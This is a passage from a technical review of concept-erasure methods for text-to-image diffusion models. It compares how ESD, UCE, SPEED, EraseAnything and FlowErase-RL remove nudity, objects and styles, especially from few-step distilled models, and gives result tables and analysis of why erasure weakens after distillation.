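*FlowErase-RL* uses FLUX schnell, a few-step model, but runs it for 12 steps instead of the usual four, so its results don't cover few-step generation.

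### What the reward contains

For nudity, the reward is

neutral score − 2·sensitive score + CLIP score

The first two scores come from a nudity classifier. The CLIP score compares the image with a version of the prompt that leaves out the nudity, so that the model learns to draw the rest of the scene. If three of four images are clearly harmless, one is explicit, and all have a CLIP score of 0.3, the harmless images receive a reward of 1.3 and the explicit one −1.7. Relative to the group, these become about +0.6 and −1.7, so the explicit image has the largest influence on the update. If all four images had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them, so a student that produces very similar images for a prompt could be hard to train this way.

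For objects and styles, the erasure reward is the CLIP score alone. A separate preservation reward scores images for unrelated prompts by how well they match their captions, minus a penalty for moving away from reference images. Each training batch uses one of the two rewards, picked at random, with the preservation reward more likely when erasure is going well and less likely when it gets worse.

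This second reward was meant to protect other concepts, but surprisingly, it was also necessary for erasure. The model kept 88.8% of its original ability to draw a gas pump without the reward and 0% with it. This suggests that the CLIP score alone is a poor signal for removing an object.

### Results against EraseAnything

The next table shows the number of body parts NudeNet detected in images for all 4,703 I2P prompts. The second column leaves out armpits, bellies and feet, as in the tests of EraseAnything. Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) changes the velocities during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

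| Method | All detections | Without armpits, bellies, feet | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 602 | 213 | 21.98 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 419 | 142 | 21.60 | 31.06 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 108 | 23.23 | 30.77 |
| DVE | 201 | 53 | 23.89 | 30.16 |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 28 | 21.27 | 32.57 |

*FlowErase-RL* removed 87% of the more explicit detections, compared with 49% for EraseAnything, but detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11. With counts this small, the increase could be due to chance or false alarms. It could also come from a weakness in the classifier that supplied the reward, because training doesn't reward the model for avoiding what that classifier misses. Using a different classifier, NudeNet, for the evaluation was a sensible precaution.

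The higher CLIP score is weak evidence of better images, because the method trains on that score directly. Some of the preservation prompts also come from COCO, the dataset used to measure the score.

*FlowErase-RL* left an average of 9% of the original nudity across I2P and six sets of adversarial prompts, while EraseAnything left 35%. EraseAnything did slightly better on one of the Ring-A-Bell sets.

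The difference was even larger for objects. The developers used an image classifier to measure how well the model could still draw ten kinds of object, such as a church or a parachute. After erasure with *FlowErase-RL*, the classifier's accuracy was 0.8% of its original value for the erased object and 98% for the other nine. The figures for EraseAnything were 79% and 72%, so it damaged the other objects more than its target. For Van Gogh's style, the methods barely differed, and ESD did as well as *FlowErase-RL*.

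Erasing several objects together was harder. Accuracy for the remaining objects fell to 71% of its original value when five were erased, and the FID rose to 75 when ten were erased. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing nudity cut detections from 743 to 29 but worsened the FID from 35 to 56.

The developers acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computing power and makes the images less varied. It also needs a reliable reward. Good classifiers exist for nudity, but someone who wants to erase an obscure character may have nothing better than a CLIP score.

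EraseFlow, the predecessor of GEM, needs no detector because it learns from a sampling run for a safe prompt and uses a constant reward. The developer only has to choose a suitable safe prompt, but the model then learns to imitate the images for that prompt instead of searching for any image without the concept.

### Closed-form edits

The cheapest approach leaves image generation alone and changes how the model reads certain words. UCE, which several of the researchers behind ESD introduced in 2024, edits a matrix W that multiplies the text vectors. Let c be the vector for the unwanted concept, a the vector for a harmless anchor, and p the vectors for concepts to keep. UCE looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

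‖W′·c − W·a‖² + Σ ‖W′·p − W·p‖²

The first term makes the edited matrix treat "church", for example, as the original treated "factory". The second keeps its output for the other concepts the same. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer without any training:

W′ = ( W·a·cᵀ + Σ W·p·pᵀ ) · ( c·cᵀ + Σ p·pᵀ )⁻¹

In practice, the program adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, because the inverse might not exist otherwise.

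The formula is attractive for distilled models because it contains no velocity, noise level, guidance scale or null-prompt prediction. It applies in the same way to a 50-step model and a single-step model.

Because UCE uses least squares, it compromises between erasing one concept and preserving the others. Suppose the concept to erase has the vector c = (1, 0), the only concept to keep has p = (0.8, 0.6), and the full identity matrix is added to make the effect easy to see. UCE moves the output for c only 40% of the way to the anchor's, and shifts the output for p by 24% of the same distance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEED* that UCE always disturbs the concepts it should keep. That is slightly too strong, because the disturbance disappears when c is at right angles to all of their vectors, but similar concepts usually have overlapping vectors.

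### Edits that leave chosen concepts unchanged

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, make preservation a strict condition. They split c into a part that the kept concepts' vectors can express and a remainder c⊥ at right angles to all of them. The edit uses only the remainder:

W′ = W + W·(a − c)·c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖²

Since c⊥ᵀ·p = 0, the output for every kept concept stays the same. Since c⊥ᵀ·c = ‖c⊥‖², the output for c becomes exactly W·a. In the example, c⊥ is (0.36, −0.48), and the edit moves the output for c to the anchor's output without changing the output for p.

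This precision requires a larger edit, about four times the size of UCE's in the example. The edit's size is proportional to 1/‖c⊥‖, so it grows as a kept concept gets closer to the erased one and c⊥ shrinks. A large edit could considerably change concepts that the developer forgot to list.

The other projection in the method's name is optional and determines the anchor. The developer picks several harmless words instead of one, and the method uses the combination closest to the erased concept. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased "church" from FLUX, using both "tower" and "factory" instead of "factory" alone reduced the remaining recognition rate from 12% to 3%.

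SPEED uses the same kind of strict condition but is designed for long lists of concepts to keep. The edit needs a direction at right angles to every kept vector, and a long list may leave none. Li and colleagues start from 1,734 artistic styles, but text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions. They calculate the edit without any protection to see how far each listed concept would move, drop those that would move less than average, and add slight variations of the rest. They also hold the empty prompt fixed, which protects the null-prompt prediction that ordinary guidance needs.

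On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED erased 100 celebrities in five seconds. A face detector then recognised them in 5.9% of images. It recognised other celebrities in 85.5%, down from 89.7% before the edit. UCE erased all 100 completely, but recognition of other celebrities fell to 20.9%. MACE, which includes fine-tuning, came close to SPEED's results but took 29 minutes. Li and colleagues also show sample images from Stable Diffusion 3, but these are not enough to judge how well SPEED works on flow-matching models.

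### Why the edit moves in FLUX

In older Stable Diffusion models, closed-form methods edit the matrices through which text enters the cross-attention layers. FLUX has no such layers, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues edit the text encoder's embedding layers, which handle each word before the encoder adds its position and combines it with neighbouring words.

They expect editing at the embedding layer to make preservation more exact, because the method works there with the same vectors that appear in its formula. By the time text reaches a cross-attention layer, the vector for "church" also depends on its position and the surrounding words. An edit that leaves the vector p unchanged can still affect p plus a position vector.

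The table below gives the percentage of FLUX images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last two columns show how many percentage points average accuracy fell for the other nine objects.

| Erased object | Not erased | UCE | Double Projections | Loss for others, UCE | Loss for others, Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 39 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Chain saw | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
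| Church | 99 | 63 | 12 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Gas pump | 100 | 73 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Tench | 89 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Garbage truck | 98 | 21 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| English springer | 82 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Golf ball | 100 | 76 | 1 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Parachute | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| French horn | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 90.6 | 23.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Double Projections erased almost everything and did less damage. (The paper's text gives 23.9% as UCE's average loss for other objects, but that figure is the rate at which the classifier still recognised the erased objects.) Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also erased "cassette player" and measured seven more classes, including loudspeakers. Accuracy on these classes fell by an average of 0.4 points with Double Projections and 4.4 with UCE.

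Some of UCE's failures may have a simpler cause than the missing projection. Its official code edits only the last word of a name, so "golf ball" becomes something like "golf sphere", which still produces images of a golf ball. This could explain the results for golf balls and gas pumps, though not for churches.

The comparison also leaves out ESD, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues consider incompatible with flow matching because it was written for noise predictions. This is a mistake, because noise predictions can be converted to velocities. The best available comparison is with *FlowErase-RL*, which erased the same ten objects about as thoroughly and also left the others nearly intact. The two studies used different settings, but there seems to be little reason to use reinforcement learning for an object with a clear name when an edit that takes seconds works as well.

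Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested only objects and styles, not broad concepts such as nudity. A closed-form edit acts on words that the developer has listed, but nudity can appear without any of those words in the prompt. In Grebe and colleagues' tests on FLUX dev, UCE hardly reduced nudity even for plain requests.

An edit to the text encoder is also easy to reverse. FLUX uses encoders that are available separately, so a user could replace the edited one with an original copy. The network that generates the images would still have everything it had learned about the concept.

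## How existing methods perform on few-step models

Most results so far come from models that run for tens of steps, but three studies have since applied the older erasure methods to models that run for one to four steps. To interpret their results, we first need to know how much unsafe content the unedited few-step models produce.

### Unedited teachers and students

Ziv and Sharif ran two teacher-student pairs on their 1,000 explicit prompts, with each model at its default settings. The table gives the unsafe rates.

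| Model | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 0.243 | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.815 |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 0.323 | 0.587 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| FLUX dev (teacher) | 0.256 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.857 |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 0.328 | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.902 |

Both students were less safe than their teachers on every measure. NudeNet flagged a third more images from SD3.5 Turbo than from its teacher, and the student's images were also more explicit. Of the images with a similarity above 0.25 to one of SD-Checker's unsafe concepts, 77% came from the student.

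Ziv and Sharif filtered explicit pictures out of their distillation data, so new training images can't explain the increase in FLUX SCFM. Stronger guidance might explain part of the increase, since FLUX SCFM runs at scale 5 and FLUX dev at 3.5. Testing both models at the same scale would show whether it does.

FLUX schnell has a NudeNet rate of 0.235, slightly below FLUX dev's. This apparent exception to the pattern is weak evidence about distillation, because schnell's teacher is unknown and may already have been safer than FLUX dev.

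In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide a better counterexample to the claim that distillation always makes a model less safe. They distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a latent consistency model themselves. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 291 exposed body parts in the teacher's images and 290 in the student's. However, in another pair, based on the Stable Diffusion derivative DreamShaper, they found more nudity in the few-step version.

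### Fewer steps and repeated tries

Ziv and Sharif found that a single model's images can also become more similar to the word "nudity", as measured by CLIP, when the model uses fewer steps. They generated 200 images for one suggestive prompt at each of several step counts, reusing the same starting noise. For FLUX dev, the similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight. For SD3.5 Turbo, it rose from 0.231 at eight steps to 0.248 at one.

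They then repeated the test on the 1,000 explicit prompts with the two slow models and an erased version of each. They chose 16 steps as a lower setting where these models still produce coherent pictures.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 0.243 | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.815 |
| | 16 | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.557 | 0.837 |
| FLUX dev | 50 | 0.256 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.857 |
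| | 16 | 0.281 | 0.589 | 0.612 | 0.842 |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 28 | 0.082 | 0.265 | 0.389 | 0.719 |
| | 16 | 0.086 | 0.285 | 0.407 | 0.714 |
| FLUX dev with EraseAnything | 50 | 0.082 | 0.255 | 0.455 | 0.763 |
| | 16 | 0.100 | 0.308 | 0.486 | 0.782 |

Fourteen of the 16 comparisons show a higher unsafe rate with fewer steps. Several differences are small enough to be chance, such as the 0.006 difference for the unedited SD3.5 Large. The largest relative increase was in an erased model, FLUX dev with EraseAnything, whose NudeNet rate rose by more than a fifth. For violent prompts, the unedited models' rates rose by 0.01 to 0.02.

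Step count doesn't explain the whole gap between teacher and student. Cutting FLUX dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its NudeNet rate by 0.025, whereas the rate for FLUX SCFM at four steps is 0.072 higher than FLUX dev's.

Erasure also helps less when users can try again. On FLUX dev, ESD reduced the NudeNet rate by 78% but the NudeNet@5 rate by only 62%. The reductions were 53% and 37% on SD3.5 Turbo, and 24% and 16% on FLUX schnell.

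With five images per prompt, the unedited FLUX dev produced 1,281 flagged images from 557 prompts, or 2.3 for each affected prompt. After ESD, it produced 286 from 212 prompts, or 1.3 each. The erased model fails occasionally on many prompts rather than repeatedly on a few, so a developer could not fix it by blocking the worst prompts. A test with one image per prompt would miss most of the prompts that can still fail.

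An erased version of FLUX dev that passes a safety test at 50 steps may still fail at 16. Developers should therefore test an erased model at the number of steps and guidance scale that people will use, and generate several images per prompt.

### The same methods on teacher and student

Ziv and Sharif applied four older methods directly to slow and fast models. They searched over learning rates and negative strengths for each model and kept the setting that erased the most while preserving image quality. The table gives NudeNet's unsafe rate, with the reduction relative to the unedited model in brackets.

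| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX dev | FLUX SCFM | FLUX schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 0.243 | 0.323 | 0.256 | 0.328 | 0.235 |
| ESD | 0.082 (66%) | 0.150 (53%) | 0.057 (78%) | 0.084 (74%) | 0.179 (24%) |
| EraseAnything | 0.148 (39%) | 0.299 (7%) | 0.082 (68%) | 0.163 (50%) | 0.161 (32%) |
| UCE | 0.185 (24%) | 0.225 (30%) | 0.211 (18%) | 0.278 (15%) | 0.182 (22%) |
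| SPEED | 0.224 (8%) | 0.289 (10%) | 0.228 (11%) | 0.308 (6%) | 0.210 (10%) |

After erasure, every student still had a higher unsafe rate than its teacher. Ziv and Sharif conclude that existing methods are markedly less effective on few-step models. But the students also started from higher rates, so the reductions suggest a narrower conclusion.

UCE and SPEED, the two closed-form methods, were about as effective on the students as on the teachers, as one would expect of edits that change only how the model processes words. UCE even removed a larger share of nudity from SD3.5 Turbo than from SD3.5 Large. But neither method removed much nudity from any of the five models.

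The two fine-tuning methods, EraseAnything and ESD, were weaker on the few-step students. EraseAnything's reduction fell from 39% on SD3.5 Large to 7% on SD3.5 Turbo, where SD-Checker measured almost no change (0.665 before erasure, 0.663 after). ESD lost less. Measured with NudeNet, its reduction on FLUX SCFM, the lightly distilled student, was within four percentage points of its result on FLUX dev. SD-Checker showed a wider gap, with a 35% reduction on FLUX SCFM and 47% on FLUX dev.

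Weaker erasure didn't mean less damage to image quality. EraseAnything lowered SD3.5 Turbo's HPSv2 score by 0.012, more than a third of the loss from cutting that model from four steps to one. ESD lowered FLUX schnell's score by 0.011 at four steps and 0.018 at one step. UCE and SPEED caused almost no loss of quality on any model.

The results also depend on the prompts. On the milder I2P prompts, ESD cut NudeNet's detection rate by 59% on SD3.5 Turbo, 72% on FLUX SCFM and 38% on FLUX schnell. With EraseAnything, the rate on SD3.5 Turbo rose from 4.5% to 4.7%.

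For violence, the ranking reversed, and EraseAnything did better than ESD. The detector Q16 flagged between 56% and 60% of the unedited students' images. ESD reduced these rates by only 9 to 11%, while EraseAnything reduced them by 23% on SD3.5 Turbo, 40% on FLUX schnell and 15% on FLUX SCFM. There are no matching results for erased teachers, so ESD's weak result may be unrelated to the number of steps.

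Adversarial prompts brought back much of what the methods had removed. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the model's weights to find a suffix for each prompt, succeeded on 94% of prompts against SD3.5 Turbo before erasure and still succeeded on 71% after ESD. On the same model, ESD worked much better against Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts don't depend on the model under attack, and reduced the success rate from 73% to 20%. On FLUX schnell, none of the four methods brought either attack's success rate below 67%.

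### Consistency models and SD-Turbo

Patel and colleagues tested older methods on SD-Turbo and two latent consistency models, based on DreamShaper versions 7 and 8. All three are U-Nets that predict noise. They ran each model for four steps without guidance.

The tests also included ESD-all, which trains both the layers that ESD-x trains and those that ESD-u trains. FADE is a fine-tuning method designed to protect concepts close to the erased one. SAFREE removes the part of the prompt's vectors that points towards the unwanted concept, without changing the model's weights.

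In the first experiment, Patel and colleagues erased either Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. They then used a face classifier to check images of the erased person and of four other actors. The table gives the percentage of DreamShaper-V8-LCM images in which the classifier recognised the right person.

| Method | Jolie, when erased | Other actors | Pitt, when erased | Other actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
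| Not erased | 61 | 68 | 58 | 68 |
| ESD-x | 0 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| ESD-u | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| ESD-all | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| FADE | 0 | 23 | 0 | 40 |
| UCE | 0 | 26 | 0 | 27 |
| SAFREE | 0 | 45 | 9 | 55 |

Every method that edits the weights removed the target person completely, but none came close to erasing only that person. After ESD-all removed Jolie, the classifier recognised the other actors in only one of 256 images. SAFREE was the most selective method, though it left some images of Pitt.

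After FADE erased Jolie, the model lost two thirds of its ability to draw the other actors. For prompts with a phrase such as "a woman" in place of a name, FADE changed the pictures only slightly (an LPIPS distance of 0.07), so a check on general image quality would have missed most of the damage.

To measure nudity, Patel and colleagues counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from I2P prompts and five sets of adversarial prompts. The LPIPS distances are for harmless prompts.

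| Method | DreamShaper-V8-LCM, detections | LPIPS | SD-Turbo, detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| ESD-x | 941 | 0.18 | 683 | 0.05 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 0.27 | 33 | 0.48 |
| ESD-all | 225 | 0.29 | 284 | 0.09 |
| Concept Ablation | 152 | 0.34 | 633 | 0.34 |
| FADE | 57 | 0.41 | 147 | 0.11 |
| UCE | 922 | 0.19 | 533 | 0.08 |
| SAFREE | 3,025 | 0.34 | 442 | 0.06 |

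On SD-Turbo, ESD failed in different ways depending on which layers were trained. ESD-x removed only 22% of the detections but barely altered other images. ESD-u removed 96%, but it changed harmless images so much that they no longer matched their captions well, and their CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 25.9. ESD-all removed 68% and did much less damage than ESD-u. This is odd because ESD-all trains more layers, and it suggests that the settings for ESD-u were too strong for this model.

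SAFREE, the most selective method for celebrities, was ineffective against nudity on both consistency models. On version 8 it removed 3% of the detections, and on version 7 the number rose slightly, while harmless images changed substantially. On SD-Turbo it removed half of the detections with little change to harmless images. Editing the prompt's vectors may work well for names but poorly for concepts that no single word expresses, as in many adversarial prompts.

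Objects were easier to erase selectively. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the target object in 64% of DreamShaper-V8-LCM's images and the other nine objects in 62%, averaged over ten kinds of object. ESD-u reduced these figures to 1% and 37%, and UCE reduced them to 7% and 58%. FADE did best among the older methods, with 0.1% and 59%. Concept Ablation removed the target almost as well as ESD-u but left the other objects recognisable in only 16% of images.

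### SDXL Turbo

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ESD and UCE on SDXL Turbo with one and four steps, and on two slow models. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the erased concept, so higher is better. The paper gives no pre-erasure figures for the slow models.

| Model and method | Steps | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
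|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, not erased | 1 | 7 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| with ESD | 1 | 7 | 59 | 1 | 2 |
| with UCE | 1 | 29 | 90 | 13 | 34 |
| SDXL Turbo, not erased | 4 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| with ESD | 4 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 83 |
| with UCE | 4 | 31 | 53 | 7 | 36 |
| SDXL with ESD | 30 | 62 | 93 | 2 | 10 |
| SDXL with UCE | 30 | 52 | 92 | 2 | 34 |
| SD 1.4 with ESD | 50 | 77 | 98 | 60 | 58 |
| SD 1.4 with UCE | 50 | 81 | 60 | 62 | 62 |

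With one step, ESD erased practically nothing. Images for unrelated prompts also hardly changed, with an average FID of 0.6 from the unedited model's images, so the training seems to have left the model almost as it was. This may be because a one-step run trains only on pure noise, where the concept direction in predicted noise is close to zero.

With four steps, ESD was erratic. It altered images for unrelated prompts considerably, but Van Gogh's style became easier to recognise than before. The 83% for parachutes may overstate ESD's success. Xiahou and colleagues describe the pictures as abstract and cartoonish, and the classifier may have missed parachutes because the images were distorted.

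Xiahou and colleagues suspect that the small number of steps is partly to blame for ESD's poor performance. But ESD and UCE also failed to remove churches from SDXL at 30 steps, and UCE did about as well on parachutes there as on SDXL Turbo. For these objects, most of the deterioration came with the move from SD 1.4 to SDXL, before any distillation. For nudity, however, ESD did much worse on SDXL Turbo, where only 25% of images at four steps were free of it, compared with 62% on SDXL.

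Concepts can be erased from SDXL Turbo. With ConceptPrune, an older method that switches off individual neurons, 71% of images generated in four steps were free of nudity. The paper that reports this result also introduces a method that retrains a single attention block, and with it 94% of images generated in one step were free of nudity.

### Incomplete removal and loss of selectivity

On few-step models, the older methods either leave much of the concept in place, as EraseAnything does on SD3.5 Turbo, or remove related concepts along with it, as ESD does when erasing celebrities from DreamShaper.

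Which failure appears depends a great deal on tuning. SafetyDPO, another older method that Patel and colleagues tested, trains on pairs of unwanted and harmless images. A setting called β keeps the edited model close to the original, and they lowered the learning rate as they raised it. On DreamShaper-V8-LCM, the results for Angelina Jolie were:

| β | Jolie recognised | Other actors recognised |
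|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 33% |
| 500 | 20% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 68% |

As β rises, the method moves from one failure to the other on the same model, and none of the three β values avoids both. A single row of this table would have misrepresented the method.

The choice of settings has a similar effect. Ziv and Sharif chose theirs partly by image quality, which excludes edits that ruin the pictures, so the remaining failures appear as incomplete removal. They also didn't measure whether the model could still generate concepts close to the erased one. HPSv2 scores could stay high after a model had lost such a concept, so their ESD models may be less selective than they look. Patel and colleagues used a fixed set of settings, and their versions of ESD were evidently strong enough to remove celebrities completely. A weaker setting might have preserved more of the other actors. All three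 studies also introduce a new method and use the older ones as baselines, which gives researchers less reason to tune the older methods well.

The same settings can give different results on different base models. With β at 250, SafetyDPO removed Jolie completely from version 8 of DreamShaper's consistency model but left her recognisable in 34% of images from version 7. ESD-x cut nudity detections by 70% on version 8, 78% on version 7 and only 22% on SD-Turbo.

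It is also unclear whether distillation causes the loss of selectivity. Patel and colleagues didn't apply ESD to DreamShaper before distillation, and ESD damages related concepts in slow models too. When Grebe and colleagues used it to erase Albert Einstein from FLUX dev, similar figures remained recognisable in only 55% of images. The loss on DreamShaper was much greater, nearly total, but the two tests used different models, settings and comparison figures.

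The evidence that distillation makes removal less complete is stronger. Fine-tuning tended to remove the least from models trained with an adversarial loss: SD3.5 Turbo, SDXL Turbo, FLUX schnell and, for some variants of ESD, SD-Turbo. It removed more from FLUX SCFM and DreamShaper's consistency models. Part of this pattern may come from the base models, since FLUX schnell's teacher is unknown and SD-Turbo descends from models that Stability AI trained on filtered images. But SD3.5 Turbo and SDXL Turbo have known teachers, and ESD left more nudity in both students than in their teachers.

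## Why the objective weakens after few-step distillation

Fine-tuning removes less from most few-step students than from their teachers, but we can't tell why from the unsafe rates. Ziv and Sharif looked for the cause inside the models by comparing students with slower models of the same family. They found several differences, though not all of them necessarily affect erasure. Other groups have proposed their own explanations.

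### Conflict between speed and erasure

The simplest explanation would be that making a model faster and erasing a concept require opposite changes to the weights. Ziv and Sharif tested this while distilling SD3.5 Large and FLUX dev with SCFM. At every eighth training step, they calculated the gradient of the ESD loss for "nudity" at the same LoRA weights and noise level, without applying it, and measured its cosine with the distillation gradient. A cosine of −1 would mean that the two gradients point in opposite directions. At 0, a small update for one loss leaves the other unchanged.

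| Noise level | FLUX dev, mean ± standard deviation | SD3.5 Large, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66–1 | −0.002 ± 0.042 | 0.011 ± 0.081 |
| 0.33–0.66 | −0.016 ± 0.095 | −0.015 ± 0.074 |
| 0–0.33 | −0.004 ± 0.044 | 0.003 ± 0.052 |

The average cosines are all close to zero, so the two losses don't consistently conflict. Individual cosines vary more than chance would suggest, with a standard deviation of up to 0.095. With millions of trainable weights, two random directions would typically have a cosine below 0.001. Some updates for speed must therefore help erasure slightly while others hinder it. Random variation between training examples also pulls the cosines towards zero, so a weak conflict could go unnoticed.

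The test covers only the first 12.5% of SCFM training, when the model is still close to its teacher. Ziv and Sharif lacked the resources to repeat it with adversarial distillation. The result therefore largely rules out a conflict between ESD and SCFM, but ESD still worked better on the SCFM student than on the others.

### A different concept direction

ESD depends on the difference between the prompted and null-prompt predictions, and few-step distillation changes the two differently. The student learns to match a guided teacher, so guidance becomes part of its prompted output, as in FLUX dev. But Ziv and Sharif point out that LADD and SCFM never train the null-prompt output directly. The same seems to hold for consistency models. *Latent Consistency Models* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes the original method, in which the teacher runs with and without the caption to produce the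 guided target, but the student runs only with the caption. The student's null-prompt output still changes during training, because it comes from the same weights as the prompted output.

The null-prompt prediction doesn't necessarily get worse when it isn't trained directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, trained students on the prompted prediction alone and tracked the errors in both predictions. When teacher and student had the same empty prompt, the null-prompt prediction improved too. When the teacher's null-prompt pass also included a reference image that the student didn't have, the null-prompt prediction got worse. Neither experiment aimed to reduce the number of steps, so they show only that an untrained prediction can improve or get worse.

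Ziv and Sharif measured the combined effect by comparing the models' concept directions for "nudity", using noisy photographs as they did in their test of FLUX dev's guidance scale.

| Student | Compared with | Cosine | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| FLUX schnell | FLUX dev | 0.07 | about 2 to 5 |

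The ranges cover different noise levels, and the absolute difference in length is greatest at high noise. The velocities have similar lengths in all the models, between about 650 and 800 units, so a longer concept direction means that the prompted and null-prompt predictions differ more, not that the predictions are larger.

Ziv and Sharif consider built-in guidance a main cause of this distortion. Guidance on its own only lengthens the vector, so it can explain the extra length but not the rotation. For FLUX SCFM, the ratio of the guidance scales, 5 to 3.5, accounts for the whole increase in length. For SD3.5 Turbo, the cosine is 0.30, so even a vector 3.9 times as long as the teacher's would extend only about 1.2 times as far in the teacher's direction. Guidance alone should have stretched the vector in that direction by the full guidance scale. Stability AI hasn't disclosed that scale,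 but SD3.5 Large normally uses 3.5.

The size of the student's steps may be a better explanation. At pure noise, an ideal teacher's velocity is the noise minus an average image, whereas a one-step student has to return the noise minus one finished picture. The student's concept direction is then the difference between two finished pictures, which also includes unrelated differences such as background, pose and lighting.

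Suppose the average image for the concept is at distance 1 from the average of all images, and each finished picture is at distance 2 from its own average, in an unrelated direction. The student's concept direction would then have length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and a cosine of 1/3 with the teacher's. These figures are close to those for SD3.5 Turbo, although the example involves no guidance. The effect would be smaller in a real student, because both pictures start from the same noise and probably share some of their layout.

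This would also explain why the target is a poor one. Let x_c be the picture that a one-step student produces for the concept and x_∅ the one for an empty prompt. With η = 1, the ESD target corresponds to the picture

2·x_∅ − x_c

which is a double-strength version of one picture with the other subtracted from it. In the teacher, the same formula combines two blurry averages, and later steps can still turn the result into a natural picture. Guo and Du report a similar problem with ordinary negative prompts. According to earlier research they cite, guidance in few-step models, especially with a single step, produces an unnatural mixture of the images for the two prompts instead of removing the unwanted element.

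A low cosine isn't a defect in itself, though. ESD uses the student's own concept direction, which correctly describes how the word "nudity" changes the student's output. The student's velocity should differ from the teacher's because each student step covers a longer part of the path. The cosine for FLUX schnell is especially hard to interpret because its teacher is unknown, and that teacher's concept direction may already have differed from FLUX dev's.

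Some evidence also suggests that distillation leaves a model's concepts largely intact. Gandikota and Bau trained Concept Sliders, which are LoRAs that strengthen or weaken one attribute, on the original SDXL and applied them to four distilled versions without retraining the sliders. A slider for muscular build changed the CLIP score by 35% on SDXL, 39% on SDXL Turbo and 34% on SDXL-LCM. If distillation had thoroughly rearranged how the network represents this attribute, the slider should have stopped working.

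The two findings are compatible because a LoRA changes the weights directly and doesn't depend on the difference between two outputs. The student may represent the concept much as its teacher did, while the difference between its outputs has become a worse guide for removing it.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Ziv and Sharif also found that heavily distilled students react more strongly to small disturbances. For each of 500 photographs mixed with noise, they added several small random changes dᵢ to the latent z and calculated

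max over i of ‖v(z + dᵢ, ∅) − v(z, ∅)‖ / ‖dᵢ‖

This is the largest change in velocity per unit of change in the latent. They measured sensitivity to the weights in the same way, by adding a little random noise to every weight matrix. The table gives each student's sensitivity divided by the slower model's, as the median over the photographs.

| Student | Compared with | Changes to the latent | Changes to the weights |
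|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX dev | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 1.81 | 2.32 |
| FLUX schnell | FLUX dev | 4.78 | 4.37 |

The result for FLUX schnell hardly depends on the number or size of the random changes. The ratio stayed between 3.7 and 4.9 with 4 to 16 changes per latent and sizes from 0.01% to 1% of the latent's length.

Few-step models are most sensitive near pure noise, whereas full-step models are least sensitive there. This may be because their ideal velocities differ. At pure noise, an ideal teacher subtracts the same average image whatever the noise, so a small change in the noise changes the velocity by the same amount, a sensitivity of 1. A one-step student has to turn different noise into different images, so changing the noise also changes the image it subtracts, which usually makes the velocity change more. Some of this sensitivity is therefore probably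 necessary for a few-step model to produce varied images.

A model that is more sensitive to changes in its weights should, if anything, be easier to change, but an update meant to remove nudity can also alter everything else. Sensitivity therefore explains damaged images more naturally than incomplete removal. It could cause incomplete removal indirectly, if Ziv and Sharif's screening for image quality left only weak erasure settings for a fragile model.

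The measurement has two further limits. Ziv and Sharif ran every model with an empty prompt, so in the students they measured the output that distillation doesn't train directly, and sensitivity could be lower for ordinary captions. They also used random changes, but erasure updates aren't random. A model can be robust to most changes and still be fragile to an erasure update, or the reverse.

### Training latents near pure noise

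The distorted direction and the sensitivity are both worst at high noise, and a student's own sampling run supplies mostly latents of this kind. With N equal steps, the network sees the noise levels 1, 1 − 1/N and so on down to 1/N. Their average is

½ + 1/(2N)

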